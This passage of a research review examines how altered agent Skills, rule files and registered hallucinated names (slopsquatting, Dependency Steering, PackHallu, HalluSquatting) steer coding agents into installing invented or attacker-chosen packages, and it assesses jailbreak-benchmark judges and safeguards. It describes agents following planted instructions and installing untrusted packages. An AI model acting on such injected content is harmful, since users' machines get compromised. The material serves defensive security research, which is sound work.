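| Which defence must fail | The model's refusal | The separation between the user's instructions and other text | The model's grasp of which packages exist, and any later check on the package |
| Who suffers the harm | Usually other people, such as victims of malware | The user | The user |
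| How researchers judge success | A person or a model decides whether the answer is harmful | They check whether the attacker's chosen result appears | They look up each package name in a registry |
| Rate without an attack | Varies widely, because models answer some harmful requests anyway | Close to zero for one chosen package | About 1% to 50% of responses, depending on the model and the tasks |

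In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker. In prompt injection and in attacks that use harmless-looking prompts to raise hallucination rates, the user is honest and doesn't know that someone has tampered with what the model reads.

The boundary between prompt injection and NPA is less clear. An NPA Skill is an attacker's text in material that an agent reads, so it meets a broad definition of prompt injection. A narrower definition also requires the model to pursue the attacker's task instead of the user's, which does not happen under NPA. Hsu and colleagues describe prompt injection as openly malicious and often aimed at a specific result, and NPA as neither.

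Wang and colleagues listed three differences between their Illusionist method and jailbreaks: Illusionist aims at factual errors rather than harmful content, is harder to notice, and needs fewer resources. Only the difference in aim holds in general. NPA also causes fabrication, but reviewers found its Skills suspicious, and each search took about 14 hours on data-centre hardware.

### When refusal is the barrier

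A jailbreak has to overcome a model's refusal, so researchers often measure how much it lowers the refusal rate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, did this for malicious code with the MalwareBench benchmark. They wrote 320 requests by hand, altered each one with 11 jailbreak methods to get 3,520 prompts, and tested 29 models. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the altered ones.

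The models therefore failed to refuse 39% of the requests before any jailbreak and 60% afterwards. If the jailbreaks never turned an answer into a refusal, about two-thirds of the apparent successes would have happened without them.

The result also depends heavily on the judge. Three language models judged the responses to the jailbreak prompts, which had an average refusal rate of 40.68%, 45.05% or 63.20%, depending on the judge. The highest and lowest rates differ by 22.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 21-point drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the jailbreaks. The three rates average 49.65%, which is hard to reconcile with the 39.92% in the abstract. GPT-4o, which gave the middle figure, agreed with human experts about refusal on 90% of 300 labelled responses, more than either other judge, so 45% is probably the best estimate.

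A model can also answer a harmful request without giving the attacker anything useful. Li and colleagues scored each answer from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (complete harmful code) and gave refusals a zero. The smallest model, CodeGen with 350 million parameters, refused 55% of the time and had an average score of 0.57, so its answers averaged only about 1.3 when refusals are excluded. Answers from DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, averaged about 3.7 on the same basis.

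Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much can depend on this. They tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that graded each answer with

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

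Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, so ratings of 4 and 3 pass with 0.625, but two 3s fail with exactly 0.5.

The researchers found the reason for the gap when they read the answers. In 31 of its 50 final responses, one model had restated the request instead of answering it. The program counted these restatements as successes because they contained no refusal phrase. The 2.7% may not be the true rate either, because nobody checked the grader against independent labels in this setting.

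Human labels also show that a jailbreak can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human judgements on two sets of responses. One set had 330 responses and no refusals, but the human labels counted only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The best automated judge wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failures in that set as successes. With one of the weaker judges, about 35% of the reported successes were failures.

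*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes scoring three things separately: whether the safeguard failed, whether the answer had enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content was accurate. If a jailbroken model writes malware that depends on an invented package, the program will not run, and a judge who is strict about accuracy would count the jailbreak as a failure, even though the same invented package would count as a success in an NPA experiment.

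### Insecure instructions in code comments

Other attacks use explicit instructions but need no jailbreak, because the model has no tendency to refuse them. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on 700 unfinished web programs, each containing a comment that plainly asked for something insecure. For comparison, the models also completed 700 everyday Python tasks with harmless instructions. Automated tools found a weakness of at least medium severity in 77.4% to 92.3% of the web programs, depending on the model, and in 1.7% to 5.1% of the everyday programs.

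The comments did not cause all of that increase. Every web program passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, while most of the everyday tasks gave the model little opportunity to write a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of the comment with the effect of the task. To separate them, researchers would have to give the models the same unfinished programs with secure comments. The attack rates also depend on which detectors are used. Without the one that looked for known insecure patterns, they were about 46% to 79%, still far above the rates for everyday tasks.

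The experiment also doesn't test a conflict between the attacker's instructions and the user's. The prompt tells the model to complete the parts that the comments mark, so a model that follows an insecure comment is also following the prompt. The results show that these models rarely object to an insecure instruction. They provide less evidence about whether a model would follow an attacker's comment when the user had asked for something else.

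Neither an insecure comment nor an NPA Skill contains the kind of request that models learn to refuse. But a reviewer who understands web security could recognise the bad result that the comment specifies, whereas a mild NPA-style instruction specifies none. The examples that Hsu and colleagues printed are much more explicit, however.

### Pushing one chosen package

In a targeted package attack, the attacker picks a package in advance and tries to make the agent use it. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call their version Dependency Steering in *Trust Me, Import This*, which shares several researchers with the NPA paper. Like NPA, Dependency Steering works through an altered Skill. An attempt succeeds if the chosen package appears among the imports, install commands or other dependencies in the model's output. The table gives results for the older package tasks.

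| Model | Any invented package, ordinary Skill | Chosen package, plain recommendation in the Skill | Chosen package, optimised Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 13.78% | 11.69% | 35.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.76% | 7.14% | 78.57% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.64% | 66.67% | 89.66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0% | 61.29% | 93.55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 87.50% | 100% |

The models that invented the fewest packages under an ordinary Skill were the easiest to steer. This suggests that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, and that knowing which packages exist does little to prevent it. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern under NPA, with a low baseline rate and a large increase.

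The test sets were small. Many of the percentages for the 32B model correspond to whole numbers out of 32, so its 100% probably means 32 tasks out of 32. The 95% confidence interval for that result is roughly 89% to 100%. Rates were lower on Stack Overflow questions, where the optimised Skill reached 62% to 64% for the same model.

Liu and colleagues wanted Skills to keep their original purpose and look legitimate, but they ran the main experiments in a mode that rewarded only the use of the chosen package, not stealth or natural wording, and allowed the package name to appear openly. The highest rates therefore show how far a Skill that doesn't need to look legitimate can steer a model. The highest NPA rates have the same limitation.

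When they removed the package's name from the Skill file or obscured it heavily, the success rate fell to 0%. This constrains the attacker, because a reviewer may also be able to find a name that the model can recover from the file. An attacker who will accept any name the model invents doesn't need to put one in the file.

PackHallu, by Wang and colleagues, tests complete coding agents and uses rule files instead of Skills to make an agent replace a well-known package with the attacker's substitute. The researchers counted only tasks on which the agent used the real package when there was no attack, so the substitution rate without an attack was close to zero by design. Across five packages and five models, the agents imported the substitute in 79.29% of these tasks on average. The import rate ranged from 41% to 99% across individual combinations of package and model. A stricter measure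 also required the finished program to run and call the substitute, which happened in 67.68% of the tasks where the agent's code had worked without an attack.

Simpler planted instructions did much worse in these agents, with one standard method averaging 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a short instruction gets lost among the agent's general instructions, tool descriptions and the rest of the rule file. Liu and colleagues used less complex inputs, which may be why a plain recommendation worked so much better for them. Their goal may also have been easier, because they only needed the chosen package to appear, whereas PackHallu had to replace a familiar one.

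Wang and colleagues call this a "package hallucination attack", but the agent's mistake is to trust a rule file that supplies the package name, rather than to invent a name itself. The researchers had already put the substitute package on a private copy of the registry, where the agent could install it like any other. Better knowledge of real packages might stop a model from inventing names, but it would not necessarily stop it from following an instruction to install a package that is available. The 79.29% is therefore evidence about prompt injection and provides little information about how often models fabricate packages.

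Dependency Steering is a borderline case. The package the attacker chooses may not exist when the model names it, so a registry check would count it as hallucinated. But because the name comes from the attacker, this is an induced hallucination in Krishna and colleagues' terms.

### Two different rates of 58%

NPA's best-known result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is 57.76%. Suppose a jailbreak also has a success rate of about 58%, measured with one attempt per request. This means the attacker got a harmful answer to about 58% of a set of harmful requests. If repeated attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the attacker would need fewer than two on average to get the content they wanted.

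The NPA figure describes ordinary coding requests. In 58% of the responses, at least one package name was missing from the registry, though the rest of the answer may have been correct and useful. The attacker gains only if they have registered one of those names and someone installs it, so the chance that a request leads to a compromise is

h × c × i

where h is the hallucination success rate, c is the share of those responses that contain a name the attacker has registered, and i is the chance that the user or the agent then installs it. If h is 58%, c is 5% and i is 40%, the result is about 1.2%. The values for c and i are only for illustration.

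That does not make NPA less serious than a jailbreak with the same reported rate, because few people ask a model for malware, while everyone who uses a coding Skill makes coding requests. At a rate of 1.2%, a Skill that handled 1,000 requests a day would lead to about 12 compromises a day, all affecting people making ordinary requests. The harm from a jailbreak depends on how many people attempt it and what they do with the answers.

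The baselines also differ. Most of NPA's 58% on this model was absent from the baseline, whereas most of the 60% in MalwareBench came from requests that the models would have answered without a jailbreak.

### Why refusal training need not reduce fabrication

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. A request for a script that sorts spreadsheets is harmless, and so is a style guide that calls for creative solutions. Even a model with perfect refusal training should therefore write the script. To avoid inventing a package, the model has to detect when it has no information about a suitable one.

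Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer because it does not know. The title of *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes abstention from refusal but links it to safety. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) separates hallucination, which it defines as false content from a model that has access to the correct facts, from the mechanisms that block answers to harmful or sensitive prompts.

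A model can be average at refusing jailbreaks and very poor at avoiding fabrication. CodeLlama 7B refused 48% of the jailbreak prompts in MalwareBench, close to the average for all 29 models, but it was the worst of the 17 models in Dasu and colleagues' test of impossible requests. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and one case can't show how refusal and fabrication are related in general.

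Munir and colleagues make a more direct comparison, though they studied insecure code rather than invented packages. They tested three of their models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned versions wrote vulnerable code only 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points less often, and all three still did so at least 84% of the time. The researchers argue that insecure code looks like any other code and so gives the model no cue to refuse. An invented package name is presumably even less likely to prompt a refusal. However, these were small open models with light safety training, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

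Safety training could still affect fabrication indirectly. A model that declines more requests of every kind will also invent fewer packages, even if its remaining answers are no more reliable. Researchers could test for an effect of the training itself by measuring how often a model answers and how often it invents packages, before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. None of these papers reports such a test.

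### Whether untargeted fabrication is an attack

Some readers may find "attack" too strong a word for NPA. The attacker cannot choose which name the model will invent, and has to predict it and register it in time. Until the name is registered, the altered Skill only causes failed installations, which inconvenience the user without helping the attacker. Slopsquatting also worked before NPA existed, so it does not require the altered Skill.

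The evidence on how well an attacker could predict the invented names is mixed. Hsu and colleagues report that 24.17% of the names invented under NPA appeared with all four models, compared with none under the ordinary Skill. This overlap would help an attacker who does not know which model a victim uses, though names copied from the Skill could explain part of it. But the share of names that recurred across three prompts was nearly the same under NPA (14.86%) and the ordinary Skill (14.08%). These percentages seem to come from small samples, since 14.08% of the 232 names counted under the ordinary Skill is not a whole number.

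There are also good reasons to use the word "attack". Security researchers call typosquatting an attack, even though typosquatters can't choose who will mistype a name. In research on image classifiers, "untargeted attack" is a standard term for altering an input so that the model gives any wrong answer. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) also uses "untargeted" attacks in its title to describe a scheme in which attackers register names that AI agents hallucinate.

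The lack of a target also has advantages for the attacker, because the Skill doesn't need to contain a forbidden request that a model might refuse or a package name that a reviewer could look up. Dependency Steering stopped working without the package name, so an attacker who wants a particular package has to include its name and risk a reviewer looking it up.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "attack" for both a single step and the whole operation. Someone who spreads an altered Skill and registers the package names that models tend to produce when using it is attacking the Skill's users in the ordinary sense. Hsu and colleagues studied only how models respond to the Skill and, for ethical reasons, registered no packages, so the 57.76% is the success rate of one step in an attack.

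Different people could carry out the two steps. An honest developer could publish a Skill that asks for adventurous, up-to-date solutions and unintentionally raise the hallucination rate. A stranger who has never seen the Skill could then register the names that models keep inventing, and the Skill's users would be as exposed as if one attacker had planned both steps.

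## Evidence from running agents and package registries

An invented package name does no harm until someone installs a package registered under it. Most NPA experiments stop once the model has written the name, but Hsu and colleagues also tested whether agents run the install command, and other researchers have registered invented names to see who would download them.

### Agents that run the install command

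Hsu and colleagues tested NPA in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. They measured how often the agent named a missing package, how often it proposed an installation and how often it ran one.

| Agent | Measure | Ordinary Skill | NPA-Stealth | NPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Named a missing package | 2.02% | 35.61% | 84.01% |
| Claude Code | Proposed an installation | 2.91% | 28.70% | 88.03% |
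| Claude Code | Ran an installation | 3.33% | 38.06% | 90.77% |
| OpenCode | Named a missing package | 1.12% | 28.56% | 65.59% |
| OpenCode | Proposed an installation | 0.00% | 31.33% | 61.40% |
| OpenCode | Ran an installation | 1.05% | 27.99% | 60.34% |
| OpenHands | Named a missing package | 1.20% | 31.97% | 80.96% |
| OpenHands | Proposed an installation | 1.30% | 33.64% | 75.81% |
| OpenHands | Ran an installation | 1.11% | 42.52% | 82.29% |

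Claude Code ran installations in 90.77% of tasks but named missing packages in only 84.01%. The installation rate can be higher, even though an agent must name a package to install it, because Hsu and colleagues used a separate set of tasks for each measure. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these figures how many of the invented names an agent goes on to install. The three rates are similar for each agent, which suggests that agents drop few invented names before installation, but only an experiment that followed the same tasks from start to finish could confirm this.

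Hsu and colleagues do not say whether the last measure counts only missing packages. It probably does, since agents install real packages all the time and the rate under the ordinary Skill is very low. The researchers registered none of the names, so a command to install a missing package could only have returned an error. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a case outside the NPA experiments where ChatGPT recommended a package to fix a failing program and the installation failed because PyPI had no such package. If an attacker had registered the name, the user would not have had that failure as a warning.

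The 90.77% may not have been measured on one of Anthropic's models. Claude Code normally runs Claude, but users can connect it to other models, and Hsu and colleagues don't say which model they used for this test. Their stated default is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model on which NPA had its largest effects.

The number of tasks is also missing. The smallest counts that would produce the three NPA installation rates are 59 out of 65, 35 out of 58 and 79 out of 96, and several of the ordinary-Skill rates match one to three cases in about 90. If Claude Code ran 59 installations in 65 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its installation rate is roughly 81% to 96%. Even with tests this small, NPA clearly had a large effect on these agents, though some of the names may have been copied from the Skill.

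The result for NPA-Stealth is harder to interpret. With this attack, agents ran installations in 28% to 43% of tasks, but the 32B model named an invented package in only 8.26% of its responses on the older package tasks. The agents had different tasks and may have had a different Skill file. An agent also takes many steps on one task, so it has more chances to name a package than a model that answers once.

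### Which names an attacker could use

Hsu and colleagues also examined the names themselves, since an attacker has to register a name before the victim's agent asks for it.

| | Ordinary Skill | Illusionist method | NPA-Stealth | NPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct invented names | 232 | 244 | 229 | 2,707 |
| Available to register | 96.55% | 97.95% | 96.94% | 99.79% |
| Recurred in all four models | 0.00% | 4.11% | 4.47% | 24.17% |
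| Recurred across three prompts | 14.08% | 11.11% | 5.92% | 14.86% |

The availability figures are high almost by definition, because a name counts as invented only if it is missing from PyPI. Hsu and colleagues also report the percentage of names that were plausible, but those percentages are identical to the availability figures in all four columns, so both sets of figures probably come from the same test.

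How often an invented package name recurs matters much more to an attacker than how many names there are. If agents make 1,000 attempts to install invented packages, each under a different name, an attacker who registers ten of those names intercepts ten attempts. If 300 of the attempts use the same name, the attacker intercepts all 300 by registering it.

NPA looks far more dangerous than an ordinary Skill because 24.17% of its names recurred across models, while none of the ordinary Skill's did. That percentage can't describe all 2,707 names, since 654 of them would be 24.16% and 655 would be 24.20%. It may come from a much smaller sample (29 out of 120 would fit). NPA-Stealth is less useful to an attacker because it produced no more distinct names than the ordinary Skill, and a smaller share of them recurred across prompts.

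The fall in the share of distinct names, from 73.7% to 54.4%, is poor evidence that NPA concentrates a model's inventions, because a larger sample lowers that share by itself. If a model picked at random from 500 equally likely invented names, its first 315 picks, about the number implied for the ordinary Skill, would include about 234 different names, or 74%. Its first 5,000, about the number implied for NPA, would include all 500, or 10%.

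Compared with that, 54.4% is high. If the counts and percentages come from the same runs, NPA seems to have led the model to many new names instead of confining it to a few. This calculation is only a rough guide, because names are not equally likely in practice and a long tail of rare ones would slow the fall. NPA could also have made a handful of names very common while adding thousands of rare ones. Hsu and colleagues' chart of the ten most frequent names shows some appearing much more often under NPA. An attacker would want to know what share of all install commands those ten account for.

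### Invented repositories and Skills

Agents also fetch code from outside package registries. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit studied invented GitHub addresses and invented Skill names on ClawHub, a public marketplace. They call registering such names HalluSquatting. The user makes a short, ordinary request, and no attacker has altered a Skill beforehand.

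A GitHub address contains the owner's account name and the project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner's. The researchers asked six models for a command to copy each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. For ten projects that were popular on GitHub in 2025 and 2026, the models gave the wrong address 92.4% of the time. For five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, the rate was 0.9%.

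The researchers attribute the gap to training data, since most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training ended. The older projects are also much more famous, with at least 180,000 GitHub stars each against 51,000 or fewer for the newer ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of fame.

In 27% of the runs on newer projects, the invented owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the account. Each of the six models repeated the project's name as the owner's name in 10% to 47% of its addresses. Overall, the models more often named a real account unrelated to the project (34% to 64%), which an attacker can't register. For five of the ten newer projects, the most common answer across the models was an unregistered address that repeated the project's name. These addresses made up about 23% to 35% of answers when each model counted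 equally. Only 18 of the 1,616 different invented addresses were both available and produced by more than one model, but even a small overlap between lists of names can expose many users if the models produce the shared names often.

Real applications differed in how often they looked up the address first. In the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched the web and 0.9% when it had not. Whether it searched depended partly on how the researchers phrased the request. The table covers five newer projects, with 100 runs for each combination of model and phrasing.

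| Request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong address | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to copy the project | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| A remark that the user needs to copy it | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| A request to print the command for copying it | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

None of these requests contains a false name or asks for creativity, and the projects are the same in every row, so this is strong evidence that harmless wording can change how often an agent invents something. The effect is very large for Gemini and runs in the opposite direction for Claude. It seems to occur because some phrasings lead the agent to look up the answer and others don't. However, printing a command is a slightly different task from carrying it out, and an agent has less reason to use its tools when the user only wants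 text. The researchers did not test package names.

The researchers then registered one invented GitHub address and tried six coding assistants 20 times each. The assistants fetched the researchers' copy in 35% to 100% of trials. When the files contained planted instructions, the assistants carried them out in 20% to 65% of trials. The public copy was harmless, and the researchers added the instructions only on their own machine.

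Skill names were even more predictable. Three assistants running the same model tried to install three Skills, ten times each, and in 85 of the 90 trials they chose a name that nobody had registered. For one popular Skill, a single invented name accounted for 38 of 40 attempts across four models. These rates do not apply to Skills in general, because the researchers chose Skills whose names an assistant was likely to shorten or whose displayed title differed from the registered name. When they reported the problem, GitHub replied that letting people register available names is expected behaviour, while ClawHub said it was considering reserving the riskiest names.

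### What happened when researchers registered invented names

Bar Lanyado's harmless "huggingface-cli" package is the best-known test of this kind. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. So some of the package's 30,000 downloads may have come from people who followed those instructions without ever asking a model.

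In a later case, which involved Skills, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered "react-codeshift" on npm on 14 January 2026. The name blends those of two real tools, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". His article *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces its first appearance to October 2025, when a developer published 47 Skills written by a language model. At least two contained commands that used the package. Other developers copied the collection, mostly without changes, and by January the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories.

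The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because automated mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package usually then drop to zero, but this one had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen concludes that agents following the Skills were trying to run it. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who downloaded the package, and a person could have run the same command. Nobody had planted the name, and the incident caused no harm.

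This is the closest real parallel to an attack through Skills. It differs from NPA because the model invented the name once, while writing the Skill, and agents then only had to copy it.

Documentation can also name packages that nobody has registered. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes finding a command for a nonexistent package in a database tool's official documentation. In August 2026, researchers exploited similar references in llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI agents to read. They found unclaimed names on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. After they registered a name, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in under an hour, as reported in The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The test shows that agents inside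 real companies will install a newly registered package. Because the names came from documentation, it doesn't measure how often models invent them.

### Malicious packages

Criminals publish malware under names that a model might hallucinate, but it is much harder to show that they chose those names because models hallucinate them.

Durnas's main example is "unused-imports", a malicious npm package with a name similar to a real tool's, "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and npm has since placed it under a security hold. A model could easily shorten the real name this way, but so could a person typing from memory. Durnas concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended.

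The largest campaign to carry the slopsquatting label began in August 2026. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, an attacker published more than 700 packages in 48 hours, all of which delivered malware that can steal data and control the victim's computer. The title calls the campaign slopsquatting, but Paul McCarty, a researcher at OpenSourceMalware, said in The Hacker News (2026) only that the names appear to be slopsquatted or randomly generated.

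Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a simpler explanation. Sonatype, a software security company, counted 846 affected components and found that many of the names combine a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. A short script could produce names like these without a language model. Neither company shows a model recommending one of the packages. Researchers could test the label by giving several models relevant coding requests and checking whether they suggest these package names.

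One reported near-miss fits the definition of slopsquatting better. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. The engineer looked at the source, found a project a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it. If the account is accurate, the attack would have worked had the engineer run the install command. But the account is second-hand and does not name the package, so nobody else can check whether models produce that name.

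Even a name cited in research on hallucinated packages may belong to a legitimate package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a paper had given as examples of hallucinations and found all four on PyPI. One of them, "tabula", is a text-table formatter last updated in 2012. A model that recommends it for extracting tables from PDF files has confused it with "tabula-py", and no attacker is involved. To show that a malicious package is slopsquatting, an investigator would need evidence that models were already producing its name when the attacker registered it.

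### No confirmed case that began with a neutral prompt

No one has shown that a harmless-looking instruction made a model more likely to invent the package in any of these cases. The developer who published the 47 Skills may well have used an ordinary request, but the request is not public, and there is no baseline to compare it with. No one has reported criminal use of an NPA Skill.

This is weak evidence that it has not happened. A registry records that someone downloaded a package, but not which Skill the agent had loaded or what the user had asked for. The victim would see an ordinary coding session in which the agent recommended a package that installed without an error. To trace such an attack, an investigator would need the agent's logs and a copy of the Skill from that day, and would then have to run the same requests with and without the Skill.

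## Tests of safeguards

A safeguard can act on the instruction file before an agent loads it, on the model's output as it is being written, or on the install command. Only Hsu and colleagues tested safeguards against NPA. The other experiments used ordinary coding requests or prompts with planted names, so they show how well a method reduces invented packages in general, but not how well it would work against a hostile Skill.

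### Auditing the instruction file

Scanners that look for suspicious wording can miss these files, and human reviewers may not stop them either. Half of the ten students in Hsu and colleagues' study were willing to enable the NPA Skill in their own work, although the group had rated it suspicious, and all ten were willing to enable NPA-Stealth.

The alternative is a behavioural audit, which tests how a Skill changes a model's answers. A reviewer gives the same model the same coding tasks with and without the Skill, looks up every package name in the same copy of the registry, and compares the invented names. If the Skill is a modified copy of a well-known one, the original is a better comparison than no Skill. The reviewer should also count the packages in each answer, to see whether the Skill makes the model less accurate or only lengthens its lists. Invented names that recur under the Skill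 also matter, because an attacker would want to register them.

Hsu and colleagues recommend auditing behaviour but did not test it as a defence. Their main experiment has much the same form, so it gives an idea of how many responses an audit would need. About ten responses under each Skill would usually be enough to notice NPA's effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while NPA-Stealth's smaller effect would take about 385. The audit also has to use the same model that will run the Skill. The Skill that raised GPT-5's hallucination rate by 28 points raised Llama-3.1-8B's by about one, so an audit using Llama-3.1-8B would probably not have detected the problem. If the publisher later edits the Skill, the audit's result no longer applies.

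A company that uses a dozen Skills could run this audit, but a marketplace would find it harder. Auditing the 238,180 public Skills in the *Context Matters* dataset on a single model would take about 183 million responses, at 385 with each Skill and 385 without. Even if every Skill were harmless, about 6,000 would seem to raise the hallucination rate by chance, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the audit on those 6,000 would clear nearly all of them.

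### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to make a model invent fewer packages. Retrieval adds the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-checking, the model verifies its answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that contain no invented packages.

Retrieval lowered DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's package hallucination rate from 16.14% to 12.24%, and self-checking lowered CodeLlama 7B's only from 26.28% to 25.51%. Fine-tuning lowered the rates much further, to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder and 10.27% for CodeLlama, but it made the models worse at programming. *PackMonitor* reports that on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the share solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama. The original study's abstract says its methods maintained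 code quality, which is not true of fine-tuning.

Newer tests of retrieval and self-checking have had mixed results. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven methods on eight small models, asking each model to recommend packages. The table shows package hallucination rates for Python, averaged across models with equal weight. The last column covers prompts that told the model to install a package that does not exist.

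| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a planted name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 73.3% |
| Always choosing the most likely token | 19.4% | 77.1% |
| Self-checking | 19.0% | 53.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 37.7% |

Always choosing the most likely token did not help when the prompt contained a false name, presumably because that name was then the most likely one. Retrieval helped most in both columns. It lowered the hallucination rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language for Python, Ruby and Rust. But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 percentage points on average across all eight. The researchers suspect that a problem with their npm index or retrieval settings caused the increase.

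Retrieval was not tested on complete programs. When the models wrote full code, self-checking increased the number of both invented and real packages. Letting a second model replace tokens when the first was unsure worked well for JavaScript recommendations, but 29% of the Rust programs one model wrote with this method had syntax errors.

The measured effect of a safeguard also depends on whether hallucinations are counted per package or per response. In *PackMonitor*'s tests, retrieval lowered Llama 3.1's hallucination rate per package from 5.71% to 5.15%, but the share of responses with an invented package rose from 8.2% to 9.0%. The model invented slightly fewer names in total, spread over more responses.

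### Editing the model and restricting its output

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to get the benefit of fine-tuning with a much smaller change to the model. Their method, BOUND, finds the parts of the network that most affect whether the model prefers real or invented names, then trains small add-on weights there to minimise

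L = λᵥL_valid + λₕL_invented + λₗL_local

L_valid is high when the model gives a low probability to real packages that it recommended before. L_invented is high when the model still gives a high probability to invented packages, and L_local is high when its other predictions change. The λ values weight the three terms. Without L_valid, the model could reduce its hallucination rate by recommending nothing.

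The added weights take up 731 kilobytes on average. They cut the package hallucination rate by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations, but by 34.0% for advice on install commands and 12.8% in code generation. These are relative reductions, so a 12.8% cut would lower a rate of 20% to 17.4%. The model seems to have learned mostly how to answer requests for recommendations, while a coding agent spends most of its time generating code, where the method helped least.

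*PackMonitor* describes a way to stop models from inventing package names in install commands. When a model starts to write a package name in a pip install command, the system blocks every token that cannot lead to one of the 706,618 names on its copy of the PyPI list. It lets the name end only when it matches a complete entry. The hallucination rate fell to zero on all five models tested, and responses took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores did not change, as expected, because those problems rarely call for an install command.

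The hallucination rate of zero applies only to pip install commands in chat answers. The researchers did not test coding agents or files that list a project's packages for later installation. They also checked only whether package names were valid, not whether the packages suited the task. With the safeguard, a model that has started to write an invented name must finish it as a real one, which may belong to an unrelated package or to an attacker.

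### Checks at installation

Hsu and colleagues tested four safeguards with the NPA Skill on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. An allowlist is a list of approved packages, and environment resolution means using the installation tools to check whether they can find everything the code needs.

| Safeguard | Hallucination success rate | Install success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 57.76% | 50.63% |
| Existence check | 59.60% | 51.12% |
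| Lookup in the registry | 60.19% | 49.88% |
| Environment resolution | 58.56% | 58.56% |
| Allowlist | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the existence check, the install success rate rose by half a point. This is odd, because a check that blocked install commands for missing packages should bring the rate to zero.

The paper does not specify whether a failed check blocked the command, warned the user or made the model try again, or whether the researchers calculated the rates before or after the check. Its appendix on defences covers only the scanners for instruction files. It also does not explain how an existence check differs from a registry lookup. The simplest explanation is that the researchers counted the names in the model's original answer, which the check did not alter. Both rates would then stay close to their levels without a safeguard, however well the check protected the user's machine.

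The allowlist must have worked differently, because it brought even the hallucination rate to zero. An allowlist is an existence check with a shorter list, so if the researchers had enforced the full PyPI list in the same way, both rates would have been zero by definition, as they were for *PackMonitor*. The table therefore seems to compare one enforced safeguard with three unenforced ones, and it does not support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that the lighter checks offer little protection.

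Existence checks have a serious weakness, which Spracklen describes in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* in Communications of the ACM. Once an attacker publishes a malicious package, its name is on the master list, so it passes the check. NPA's two success rates can't show this weakness because they count only missing names, and a name would no longer be counted once an attacker had published a package under it.

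An existence check is still useful because it can keep an unregistered package name out of a project's files, where it might remain for months until somebody registers it, as happened with "react-codeshift".

### Judging packages that exist

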